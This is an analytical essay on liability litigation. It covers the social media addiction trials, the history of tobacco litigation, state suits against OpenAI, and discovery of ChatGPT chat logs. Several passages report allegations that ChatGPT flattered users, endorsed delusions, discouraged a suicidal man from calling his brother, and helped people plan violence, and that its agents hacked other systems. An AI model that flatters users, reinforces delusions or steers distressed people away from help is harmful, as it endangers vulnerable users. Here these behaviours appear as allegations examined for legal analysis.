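A better experiment would show two groups the same posts through different features. The companies' lawyers asked Bagot whether she knew of such an experiment, and she couldn't name one. Lembke testified that people who become addicted to YouTube typically start with one type of video and end up watching things they never meant to watch. If that is right, the subject of the videos matters less than the way YouTube serves them, but her testimony is a clinician's description rather than a controlled comparison.

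### The case against admitting them

Some of the experts had been more cautious outside court. In 2025 Telzer co-authored a paper describing the links between teenagers' social media use and wellbeing as "inconclusive". In her testimony, she said researchers could now be confident that social media use contributes to depression. She had contradicted this in a 2023 interview, which she explained by saying that much better evidence had appeared since. Kuhl said the paper had five authors, who might not have reviewed the same studies as Telzer did for the case, and that the companies could confront her with it at trial. The companies could also cite a National Academies report that found too little evidence that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

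The size of the effect is another problem. The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found a correlation of −0.056 between hours on social media and teenagers' wellbeing, which accounts for about 0.3 per cent of the variation, and argued that it was too small to matter. Twenge counted it as support because it was in the direction she expected. Cingel's testimony that a sizeable group of teenagers is susceptible to harm is a better answer to the objection, because an average across all teenagers could hide the effect on that group.

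Defence lawyers have also questioned whether social media addiction exists. Law360's *Courts Must Stick To The Science On Digital Addiction Claims* criticises the federal court for going straight to causation without asking whether frequent use is an addiction, or whether the law should compensate people for it. The main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses doesn't include social media addiction. Kuhl held that an expert may still believe it exists, and Lembke used criteria close to those the manual uses for drugs and alcohol, such as craving and loss of control. The objection has some force because the plaintiffs rely on addiction to link design to depression. Brooks can avoid it because the manual lists the delusional disorder he alleges.

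Kuhl repeatedly wrote that the companies had "failed to show" something, and criticised them for misdescribing testimony. In one instance, they quoted a video of Telzer using words that weren't in it. OpenAI might do better before another judge if it presents stronger evidence and quotes it more carefully.

### The K.G.M. trial

K.G.M. began watching YouTube at six and joined Instagram at nine. She said she had become unable to stop using the apps, and blamed them for her anxiety, depression and distress about how she looked. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled on confidential terms before the trial.

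Meta attributed K.G.M.'s problems to a turbulent home life and stressed that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. A therapist's failure to identify a cause is weak evidence against it, because therapists can work only with what patients tell them. Sewell Setzer's therapist didn't know about Character.AI, so he blamed social media. YouTube said that it was more like television than a social network, and that K.G.M. had used it less as she grew older. By its figures, she had watched its short videos for about a minute a day on average.

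Under the test Kuhl had described before the trial, K.G.M. had to prove that each company was negligent in designing or operating its platform and that the design or operation was a substantial factor in her harm. Her claim could therefore succeed even if her home life had also contributed. The jurors also had to exclude any harm that came from what other people had posted, which Kuhl had conceded in her ruling on the experts "may not be an easy task".

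On 25 March the jury found both companies negligent. It also found that they should have warned people that their products could harm young users, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026). The jury set compensation at $3 million and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. It then added $3 million in punitive damages, meant to punish and deter, with Meta to pay $2.1 million and YouTube $900,000.

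Both companies asked for a new trial or for judgment notwithstanding the verdict, which lets a judge override a jury when the evidence could not support its decision. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused on 9 June. An appeal court could still disagree, particularly about Section 230, but the press had reported no appeal ruling by early December.

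### What the verdict establishes

The jury decided that the two companies' negligence was probably a substantial factor in one woman's illness. In California, only nine of the 12 jurors have to agree. The jurors heard witnesses the lawyers had chosen and prepared, and they could not observe how K.G.M. would have turned out without Instagram. Their verdict is a judgement about existing evidence, so it adds nothing to what researchers know about teenagers in general.

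The jury used the percentages to divide responsibility between two defendants. It did not find that Instagram caused 70 per cent of K.G.M.'s depression, and no study could measure such a share in one person. The punitive damages depended on how badly the companies had behaved, which is separate from how much harm they did.

The verdict is better evidence of how jurors decide than of whether social media causes harm. It shows that a plaintiff can persuade a jury that software harmed her even when she had a troubled home life, there is no agreed diagnosis of addiction, and the research is disputed. That will affect how much companies, perhaps including OpenAI, are willing to pay to settle. But this is only one verdict, and another jury might have decided differently.

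### The trial that didn't happen and the federal cases

A second Los Angeles trial was to combine the cases of two teenagers, S.J., who is 16 and lives in Illinois, and K.D.B., who is 18 and lives in Mississippi. Both blamed social media for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The companies settled before a jury could decide the cases. TikTok and YouTube settled first. Meta followed during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, and Snap agreed to settle on 2 November 2026. The terms are confidential.

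A few weeks earlier, the two sides had argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes (Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*). Violence at home can cause depression by itself, and it might also drive a child to spend more time on a phone. That would make it a confounder, so the companies had a good reason to raise it. But a jury could also hold it against the family, or forget that the apps need not be the only cause. A plaintiff might also use the evidence to argue that an unhappy child was more easily addicted. The press reported no ruling before the settlements.

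Evidence about a teenager's home life could be harder to exclude in a chatbot case than in the social media trials. Lawyers can try to keep a police report or a relative's testimony from the jury, but a teenager who confided in ChatGPT may have described his home life in the very messages his parents need as evidence. Jurors who read his account of a violent argument to understand ChatGPT's reply would also learn about the argument.

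In the federal social media cases, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers has also admitted much of the plaintiffs' expert testimony on general causation. In *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026), lawyers from the defence firm Hollingsworth LLP argue that she left the jury to assess flaws in the experts' reasoning, when the 2023 reform of Rule 702 required her to assess them herself. They contrast her decision with recent ones over a Sig Sauer gun and the blood pressure drug valsartan, in which judges excluded experts after closely checking how they had applied their methods.

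The companies have a better argument about features in Gonzalez Rogers's court than they had in Kuhl's. In 2023 she ruled on the alleged defects one by one, holding that Section 230 protected some, such as endless feeds, but not others, such as poor parental controls. MLex's *Social media companies argue for excluding experts in US social media suit* (2025) reports the companies' complaint that the plaintiffs' experts had ignored these "feature-by-feature" rulings. This can matter even if the science is sound, because an expert who blames all the features together may be attributing harm to one for which the jury can't award damages.

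Gonzalez Rogers was stricter with two defence experts. On 30 March 2026, before a trial due in June, she excluded three of their opinions and barred testimony that social media isn't harmful to children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). In February she had let a Kentucky school district, Breathitt County, take its claims against the companies to a jury.

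Showing that a product is harmless takes more than pointing out gaps in the evidence against it, which explains the apparent imbalance. An expert for OpenAI could safely say that nobody has shown ChatGPT raises the suicide rate, but would have far more trouble justifying the claim that it doesn't. The *Lyons* case is in the same federal court, though before a different judge.

### How the chatbot cases differ

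Other people wrote most of what K.G.M. saw, so her lawyers had to build their case on scrolling and notifications rather than the posts. ChatGPT's replies, however, are written by OpenAI's own model. Section 230 protects companies only for information that someone else provides, so OpenAI would struggle to rely on it, and a family can ask the jury to blame the words themselves. But blaming the words also gives OpenAI a more direct free-speech defence.

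Researchers can also run the kind of experiment on chatbots that Bagot couldn't name for social media. They can keep the topic the same, change only the chatbot's manner and see how people respond. Kirk and colleagues did something close to this with friendliness, and Ibrahim and colleagues with sycophancy. Neither team measured delusions or suicide, but their method separates the effects of the disputed design from those of the conversation's subject much better than a survey of screen time does.

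Instagram selects posts for each user, but many people see the same post, and all users scroll in the same way. These similarities helped the plaintiffs on general causation. Christakis compared the platforms to brands of cigarettes, since doctors warn people not to smoke without testing each brand separately. Kuhl accepted the comparison because the companies hadn't proved that their apps differed enough to matter. OpenAI could easily produce such proof, because in its own tests, two versions of GPT-5 released within months of each other behaved very differently.

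However, a chatbot's individual replies help the families prove specific causation. Usage records can show that a girl spent six hours on Instagram one Saturday, but not which of several hundred posts upset her. A chat log can show that a man told ChatGPT he was thinking of ringing his brother, that ChatGPT discouraged him, and that he then wrote that he wouldn't. His family would still have to prove that the call would have saved him.

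The largest difference between the social media and chatbot cases is the amount of research. Goldfield could limit his main review to meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, and still find enough from the previous five years. Twenge had published more than 30 papers on social media and teenagers' mental health. Nobody could write an equivalent report on chatbots and psychosis yet. The closest match to Twenge's experiments is the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which giving up AI for two weeks slightly reduced loneliness. Unlike the experts Kuhl admitted, who had a large body of disputed evidence to interpret, an expert on chatbots would often have to explain why there is so little evidence.

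K.G.M.'s injury also built up over years, and depression varies in severity. A jury could think she would have been unhappy anyway and still compensate her for being made unhappier. Brooks could seek damages on the same basis if ChatGPT prolonged or intensified a delusion. Kuhl noted that California juries can award damages for emotional distress without expert evidence, which might help Brooks with part of his claim.

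Unlike K.G.M., the Raines have to prove that their son would have survived without ChatGPT, because death isn't a matter of degree. They may also have to show that his suicide doesn't relieve OpenAI of liability, an issue K.G.M. didn't face.

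## Tobacco litigation and suits by states

Smokers who sued cigarette makers had strong epidemiological evidence, which the families suing OpenAI lack, but for about 40 years they won almost nothing. The companies began paying large sums only in the 1990s, after their internal papers became public and state governments sued them over deception and public costs. Nine states have now brought similar claims against OpenAI.

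### Why smokers kept losing

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who later set out the nine considerations, compared 649 men with lung cancer and 649 male hospital patients with other illnesses. Two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the other patients, so the odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high in the cancer group. Two American researchers published similar findings that year. Doll and Hill then followed about 40,000 British doctors, and by 1956 the heaviest smokers were dying of lung cancer at more than 20 times the rate of non-smokers. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and that the average smoker's risk was nine or ten times a non-smoker's.

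A relative risk of 10 gives a 90 per cent probability of causation, so a typical smoker with lung cancer could easily satisfy the doubled-risk rule. But proving causation did not guarantee a win. In 1960 a federal jury in Miami found that Lucky Strikes, which Edwin Green had smoked for about 30 years, were a cause of his fatal lung cancer. The jury also found that American Tobacco could not have known of the danger, and the company won after a second trial and years of appeals.

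From 1966 every cigarette packet sold in the United States carried a health warning, so the companies could argue that smokers knew the risk and chose to take it. They argued this in court while denying in public that the link between smoking and disease had been proved. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, the summary of tort law that Judge Conway later used in *Garcia*, also helped them. Under its 1965 commentary, "good tobacco" was not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking might be harmful.

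Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman who had smoked since 1942, sued three cigarette makers in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. The companies' experts testified that she had an unusual type of tumour that smoking doesn't cause. In 1988 the jury rejected that argument. It found that Liggett, whose brands she had smoked first, should have warned her before 1966, but it held her 80 per cent responsible for her illness. Under New Jersey law, a plaintiff who was more than half at fault could recover nothing, but the jury awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett's advertising had in effect promised that its cigarettes were safe.

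An appeals court overturned that award. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the US Supreme Court then held that the federal law on warning labels barred claims that cigarette advertising after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings. Claims that the companies had lied could go ahead. The family faced a second trial and dropped the case that November.

By then the case had lasted nine years and taken millions of dollars' worth of lawyers' time, as the companies had intended. In 1988 a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, paraphrasing General Patton, wrote that the industry had won its cases by "making that other son of a bitch spend all of his" money.

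OpenAI can't rely as heavily as tobacco companies did on the argument that users knew the risk. Cigarette packets had carried warnings for 17 years when Cipollone sued, whereas few people in early 2025 had heard that a chatbot might worsen a delusion. The families also share their costs across dozens of coordinated cases. But personal choice may be a stronger defence in a suicide case than it was in cigarette cases, because many courts have traditionally treated the death itself as the person's choice.

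### What the internal papers changed

In 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received about 4,000 pages of internal papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the company, had secretly copied them. In a 1963 memo, Brown & Williamson's top lawyer had written that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". A few weeks before the papers reached Glantz, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

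Two years later a jury in Jacksonville, Florida, saw some of these papers and awarded Grady Carter, a smoker with lung cancer, $750,000 against Brown & Williamson. The company appealed but paid him in 2001. The medical case against cigarettes had already been strong for more than 30 years when the jury ruled, so the papers probably made a difference, although public opinion had also turned against the industry.

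Minnesota's attorney general, suing alongside a health insurer, obtained far more. The companies had to produce about 35 million pages. They withheld many thousands of documents, claiming the privilege that protects confidential legal advice from lawyers. But the privilege doesn't cover communications that further a crime or fraud, and the judge found that the companies had used lawyers to hide scientific research. In 1998 he ordered them to hand over about 39,000 of the disputed documents. Minnesota settled that May for more than $6 billion.

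In November 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 other states for about $206 billion over 25 years. The agreement required them to put documents from the litigation on public websites. The University of California, San Francisco now keeps an archive of more than 14 million documents, which anyone can use to check what the companies knew and when.

These papers helped smokers with the questions on which Green and Cipollone had lost, namely whether the companies knew of the danger and whether smokers had chosen freely. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler, ruling in a case brought by the federal government, drew heavily on the archive to find that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking and had adjusted their cigarettes' nicotine to keep people addicted. None of the papers altered the relative risk of lung cancer, but for the harm itself she could rely on epidemiology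 that was already half a century old.

An email in which an OpenAI engineer worried that GPT-4o was too flattering would be like the 1963 memo. It could prove that the company knew about the flattery, but not that flattery causes psychosis. A company's files can help with general causation only if they contain data on what happened to users, such as a comparison of outcomes among users of two versions of a model.

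### What *Engle* settled for everyone

Florida's courts found a way to spare plaintiffs from proving the same facts in thousands of trials. *Engle v. Liggett Group* began in 1994 as a class action, a single suit on behalf of all Floridians whose addiction to cigarettes had made them ill. In 1999 a jury found that smoking causes lung cancer and other diseases, that nicotine is addictive, and that the tobacco companies had sold defective cigarettes and concealed the danger. The jury later awarded the class $145 billion in punitive damages.

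In 2006 the Florida Supreme Court threw out the $145 billion award and ruled that the smokers' circumstances varied too much for one trial. But it kept most of the common findings and let the smokers rely on them in separate suits, and thousands sued. Each plaintiff still had to prove that the smoker was addicted and that the addiction caused the disease. The companies could argue that the smoker could have quit, or had a different illness, and they won many of these trials.

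The tobacco companies also complained that the common findings were too vague. The 1999 jury had heard several theories of what was wrong with cigarettes and didn't specify which it accepted. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that objection in 2013, reasoning that the findings covered conduct common to all the cigarettes.

The objection would be much stronger for chatbots. If a jury found that "ChatGPT" was defective between 2024 and 2026, nobody could tell whether the finding covered the version Allan Brooks used or the one Mathias Habib used a year later. Common findings might work if each were limited to one version and one behaviour. A jury could find, for instance, that GPT-4o as it stood in April 2025 endorsed delusions more often than a feasible alternative. Brooks would then only have to prove that he used that version and that the endorsement made him ill.

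### How states avoided the individual smoker

Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in May 1994 to recover what it had spent on treating smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poorer people. Other states followed. The companies' usual defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, didn't fit these cases because the states were suing over their own spending.

Suing over costs also made individual causation less important. Suppose a state has spent $1 billion treating smokers with lung cancer. If smokers are 10 times as likely as non-smokers to get the disease, the state can attribute about $900 million of that to cigarettes without deciding which patients would have fallen ill anyway. Florida passed a law in 1994 that let it prove causation with statistics in this way and removed defences based on the smoker's own conduct. The state's Supreme Court upheld most of the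 law, but ruled that the companies were entitled to know which patients the state was claiming for.

A suit by a state could in principle help where a risk is too small for any one family to prove its case with statistics. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1 per cent, a state could claim about 1 per cent of the public cost of its users' suicides. But the state would first have to measure an effect that small, and researchers haven't yet measured any effect.

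Deception claims require even less proof. A state suing under its consumer protection law usually has to prove that the company misled the public, and it can collect a penalty for each violation even if nobody was hurt. Minnesota's suit included such claims.

### New Mexico's two decisions on Meta

New Mexico used both approaches against Meta. On 24 March 2026, the day before the K.G.M. verdict, a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million in civil penalties for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they weren't. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* describes the verdict as a finding that Meta hid the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused. The penalties punish misleading statements and don't compensate any child. The jury didn't have to work out what had made a particular child ill.

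In August a judge, sitting without a jury, found that Meta had helped fuel New Mexico's youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), citing CNBC, quotes him as calling the platforms a "significant contributing factor". It adds that $420 million is for treatment, and that he declined to order changes to Meta's algorithms because of possible conflicts with Section 230 and the First Amendment. Meta said it would appeal.

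The judge's finding concerns a whole population, so a teenager in Albuquerque who sued Meta would still need evidence like K.G.M.'s. The jury's verdict would be even less useful for proving causation, although it could help show what Meta knew.

Later that month, Meta settled claims by nearly every state, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, and agreed to add stronger child safety measures. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, puts the settlement at $18 billion, while *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, gives $16.7 billion. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes the payment as "up to" $18 billion, so the amount may depend on later events.

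### The states' suits against OpenAI

In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI in the first state suit over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims against the company, nine of them also against Sam Altman personally. Florida alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it could encourage suicide, help people plan violence, and make teenagers dependent on it.

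Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their suits on 14 October. The complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix point out, so they are not eight independent investigations reaching the same conclusion. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, compared the coordination to the suits over tobacco and opioids. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, wanted parents from his state on the jury that decides "what the Nebraska harm was", according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026).

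How much causation the states must prove depends on the claim. Florida's complaint contains almost every variety.

| Claim | What Florida must show | How much causation remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practices | Statements or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | None for a false claim about testing; possibly general causation for a claim that ChatGPT is safe |
| Unfair practices | Conduct that is unethical or substantially injures consumers | Harm to consumers as a group, if Florida relies on injury |
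| Children's data | Collection from under-13s without proper notice or parental consent | None |
| Negligence, design defect and failure to warn | A breach or defect that was a proximate cause of harm | General causation, plus proof linking the breach or defect to the losses claimed |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | A false statement that people relied on and that led to injury | As much as in a private suit, plus reliance |
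| Public nuisance | Conduct that harms public health | Harm to the population |

Even the deception claim, which looks like the easiest, can require proof of causation. Florida objects to two kinds of statement. One is that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. If OpenAI's records showed that it had skipped tests it claimed to have run, the state could prove that statement false without finding an injured user. The other is an advertising line, "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". To prove it false, Florida has to show that ChatGPT is unsafe for teenagers, or at least that its safeguards often fail. Florida alleges that using ChatGPT can lead to self-harm, cognitive decline and addiction, and an expert who testified to that would face the same gaps in the research as an expert for the Raines.

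Florida might avoid those gaps by relying on the advertised safeguards. A researcher could open an account as a 14-year-old, send a few hundred messages about self-harm, and count the dangerous replies. If a third were dangerous, a reasonable parent would probably feel misled by the advertisement, regardless of what later happened to teenagers who used ChatGPT.

OpenAI can answer that some of the statements Florida objects to are too vague to be false. For example, no test could prove or disprove OpenAI's description of safety as core to its mission. The state also complains that OpenAI's advertisements don't mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but ChatGPT has long displayed that warning on its own screen.

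Florida's complaint also creates a difficulty for its own product liability claim. It pleads that ChatGPT is a product under the state's strict liability law, but elsewhere it describes chatbots as providing "an online service". Florida needs that description because the federal children's privacy law it cites applies to websites and online services. Florida could rely on Conway's approach in *Garcia*, where an app could be a product for some purposes and not others, but OpenAI's lawyers will surely quote the "online service" passage.

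Most of the October suits avoid that dispute by relying on consumer protection law. Arizona's claims are typical, and Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, sorts them into five groups. The state alleges that OpenAI made false statements about safety, age ratings and human oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI concealed its use of sycophancy and human mannerisms to foster dependency, sold an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks, and let ChatGPT give unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice. Finally, it alleges security failures that let AI agents hack other systems, a claim unrelated to whether a conversation can drive someone to suicide. Arkansas adds claims of negligence, public nuisance and defective design, which require it to prove more about causation.

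Nuisance claims are risky for a state. The judge in New Mexico's case ordered the creation of a fund to reduce the harm, a common remedy for a nuisance. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product.

OpenAI has broadly denied misleading anyone about safety but has not yet responded in detail. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and wants rules that apply to the whole industry. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day. That average could include a few very heavy users. If 99 teenagers spent ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and one spent six hours, the average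 would be 13.5 minutes.

The penalties could be large even if no state proves an injury. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and under its law a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A court that counted 50,000 violations could impose $500 million. The total would depend on whether the court counted each advertisement, account or conversation as a separate violation, and that count would have little to do with how many people ChatGPT harmed.

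States can also get documents earlier than families can, because attorneys general have powers to investigate before they sue. *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* (Miller, 2026) reports that a group of attorneys general was demanding OpenAI's internal documents on minors' safety and user data by June. The October complaints came too soon to draw on much of this material, so they rely mainly on evidence that was already known, such as chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts.

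### How far the tobacco comparison holds

*The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), a lawyer's article in National Law Review, places the ChatGPT cases in a line of litigation that runs from tobacco and asbestos to opioids. The comparison works fairly well for legal strategy, but it makes the plaintiffs' scientific evidence look stronger than it is.

Nobody has measured the relative risk of suicide for chatbot users, but for the average user it can't be as large as the relative risk from smoking. A tenfold risk would raise the expected number of suicides among ChatGPT's users from 72,000 a year to 720,000, roughly the total for the whole world. ChatGPT could still multiply the risk for a small group of users.

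Another difference is that lung cancer is rare in people who have never smoked, so smoking is the likely cause when a smoker develops it, whereas suicide and psychosis have many possible causes. But a family suing over a chatbot may have a log of what the chatbot said just before the harm, while no smoker could show a jury which cigarette had caused the cancer or what the company had told him just before he smoked it.

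Some Replika users credit their chatbot with talking them out of suicide, a benefit smokers don't claim for cigarettes. Such benefits matter little in a family's suit if the log shows that ChatGPT harmed their relative, but they may matter a good deal in a state's. Under the legal test Florida quotes for an unfair practice, a court considers whether benefits to consumers outweigh the injury, so OpenAI could offer evidence that its chatbot prevented suicides. That evidence would be no defence to a claim that OpenAI lied about its testing. Tobacco companies also argued that their product had benefits, because smokers who died young saved states money on pensions and nursing care, and the argument was very badly received.

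Cigarettes also changed slowly enough for Doll and Hill to follow smokers for decades. By contrast, Florida's complaint lists seven models or model families released since ChatGPT's launch, including two in successive months of 2026. The states may have to prove that particular statements were false about particular versions, since an advertisement that was misleading about GPT-4o could be accurate about its successor.

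Tobacco companies could control nicotine precisely, which made it easier to prove that they had designed cigarettes to be addictive. A chatbot's manner, by contrast, emerges from training, and its engineers may not be able to explain why it wrote a given reply. A state alleging that OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic to keep people talking would want evidence that the company compared versions, saw that flattery increased use, and released the flattering one for that reason. Evidence that OpenAI noticed accidental flattery and tolerated it would support a claim of carelessness more than a claim of deceit.

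Concealment may be harder to prove as well. For decades the tobacco companies publicly disputed the evidence that smoking kills. OpenAI, by contrast, acknowledged in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o "overly supportive but disingenuous". Adam Raine had died earlier that month. In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning. These disclosures weaken any claim that it hid the problem after Adam's death. They don't show what it knew before then, and they give the plaintiffs a date from which OpenAI can hardly deny knowing about it.

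## How discovery reaches an AI company's records

OpenAI chose what to tell the public about GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 and about suicidal users that October. Plaintiffs who want the records behind those announcements have to get them through discovery, and useful evidence can be lost at every stage.

### Which records matter

An AI developer may hold at least nine kinds of record that a plaintiff would want.

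| Record | Question it could help answer | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat logs | What did the user and the model write, and in what order? | Specific causation, defect |
| Moderation scores, which rate how dangerous a message seems | When did the software flag this user? | Mainly knowledge |
| Model versions and system prompts (a company's standing instructions to a model) | Which product wrote the reply? | Defect; causation only if experts use them to rerun conversations |
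| Training and reward data | Did training favour flattering replies? | Defect and knowledge |
| Launch reviews | Who raised a risk before release, and who overruled them? | Knowledge only |
| Safety evaluations | How often did this version reply dangerously in tests? | Defect and knowledge |
| A/B tests, which randomly give users different versions | Did one group fare worse than the other? | General causation, defect and knowledge |
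| Retention metrics | Did a change keep people coming back? | Motive, and how much people used it |
| Incident reports | What had users and relatives already complained about? | Mainly knowledge |

Only the chat logs and the A/B tests bear directly on causation. Incident reports, like the early complaints about Chantix, have no comparison group.

### Keeping the evidence

A company must stop destroying relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A family has the same duty, and could damage its case by wiping a dead son's phone. But OpenAI can't know which users' families will sue, and it normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it.

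A court order in a copyright case happened to save many deleted chats. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York, alleging among other things that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all of ChatGPT's output, including deleted and temporary chats, as Belanger (2025) reports in *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. OpenAI objected that this weakened its users' privacy. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June because he thought it reasonable to infer that some users delete chats to hide copyright infringement.

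The duty to save new chats lasted until that September, so it covered the months when much of the harm in the first eight California suits allegedly occurred. It began too late to preserve anything Adam Raine might have deleted the previous winter.

A saved log is also less useful if the model that produced it is no longer available. To find out how a safer version would have answered Adam, experts need the original model, its system prompt and whatever ChatGPT had stored about him. Without those, they would have to test a similar model and argue about how closely it matched the original.

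A federal judge can tell jurors to assume that lost data was unfavourable to the company, but only after finding that the company meant to keep the data from the other side. If the company lost the data through carelessness, the judge can order only milder remedies.

### Requests, samples and sworn testimony

Each side then asks the other for documents. In federal court, a request must be relevant and proportionate, meaning its likely benefit justifies the cost and intrusion. California judges also weigh the burden of a request against its value.

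OpenAI's requests to the Raine family show how intrusive discovery can be. The company asked for all documents about memorial services for Adam, including videos, photographs, eulogies and guest lists, according to Futurism, which cites a document seen by the Financial Times. The family's lawyers called this "intentional harassment".

The request has some bearing on causation, since people at the funeral may have known how Adam was coping before he used ChatGPT. But OpenAI could get their names by asking who his friends and teachers were. Eulogies are poor evidence of a person's mental state, because speakers at a funeral usually leave out the worst of what the person went through. Requests like this may also deter other bereaved families from suing, and courts would then never see their relatives' chat logs.

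OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that it compresses old conversations and can then search them only by a few details, such as the date. To answer a request for every chat that mentions a given phrase, it would have to decompress billions of them. The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million.

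Such samples have to be very large when the relevant conversations are rare. The publishers' expert estimated that between 1 and 6 conversations in every 100,000 reproduced their work. At the lower rate, a sample of 20 million would contain about 200 of them, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14 per cent. At that rate, a sample of 20,000 would probably contain none.

A sample designed for a copyright case would help answer few of the questions in a suit over a death. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample left out deleted and temporary chats, which people in distress may be especially likely to use. It also consists of separate conversations, so an expert could count how often ChatGPT endorsed a delusion but couldn't follow one user from his first odd idea to his breakdown. For that, the expert would need a sample of users, with months of conversations from each.

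Lawyers also question witnesses under oath before trial, in depositions. An engineer can explain what a column labelled "risk" measured, or why the company released one version and dropped another. By then the engineer may have forgotten or moved to another company. A lawyer may also stop the engineer from repeating legal advice.

### The order for 20 million conversations

In October 2025 the publishers asked for the whole sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI offered to search it and hand over only the conversations connected to the publishers' work. The publishers' own expert estimated that there would be between 200 and 1,200 of these. OpenAI also proposed using automated labels to measure how people used ChatGPT more generally, so that nobody would have to read the other chats.

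Wang ordered OpenAI to produce everything. Her *Order* relied on the existing protective order, which restricts who may see material produced in discovery, and on OpenAI's work to remove names and other identifying details. She also cited a case in which the AI company Anthropic had to hand over a sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered that sample voluntarily.

Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that he saw no rule requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome method. He also agreed that chats with no copied articles could be relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on how people normally use ChatGPT.

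A family could use that reasoning against OpenAI. If the company argues that ChatGPT usually responds well to people in distress, the ordinary conversations become evidence about whether it does. The family would also have good reason to distrust a search that OpenAI ran alone. A search for words such as "suicide" would miss the messages of a boy who wrote only that he wanted to be with his late grandfather.

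Stein's reasoning about privacy is less convincing. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped telephone calls, and he answered that ChatGPT's users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company, as the law firm Jones Walker reports. But someone who asks a chatbot about a rash hasn't agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read the question. The users also had no chance to object.

Conversations with the names removed can still include medical details or money troubles. In 2006 the internet company AOL released searches by 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters still identified one of them. OpenAI also complained that Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its own staff's ChatGPT conversations, which contained private information of the same kind.

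The risk would be greater in a suit over suicide, because the most relevant chats would be among the most painful ones OpenAI holds. A classmate could probably recognise a teenager from an account of a divorce, a school and a bad week in March. The Raines don't need anyone else's chats to show what ChatGPT wrote to their son. For general causation, they could ask for totals from OpenAI's experiments, which would expose no one. A judge could let only a few experts read strangers' conversations, on a secure computer, and only for disputes that totals can't settle.

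### Access to one person's log

Stein-Erik Soelberg posted some of his conversations with ChatGPT online before he killed his mother, Suzanne Adams. Fortune reports that the public conversations contain no specific discussion of killing her or himself. In December 2025, her estate alleged that OpenAI was refusing to provide the rest, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025). As summarised in Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*, the complaint says that OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement.

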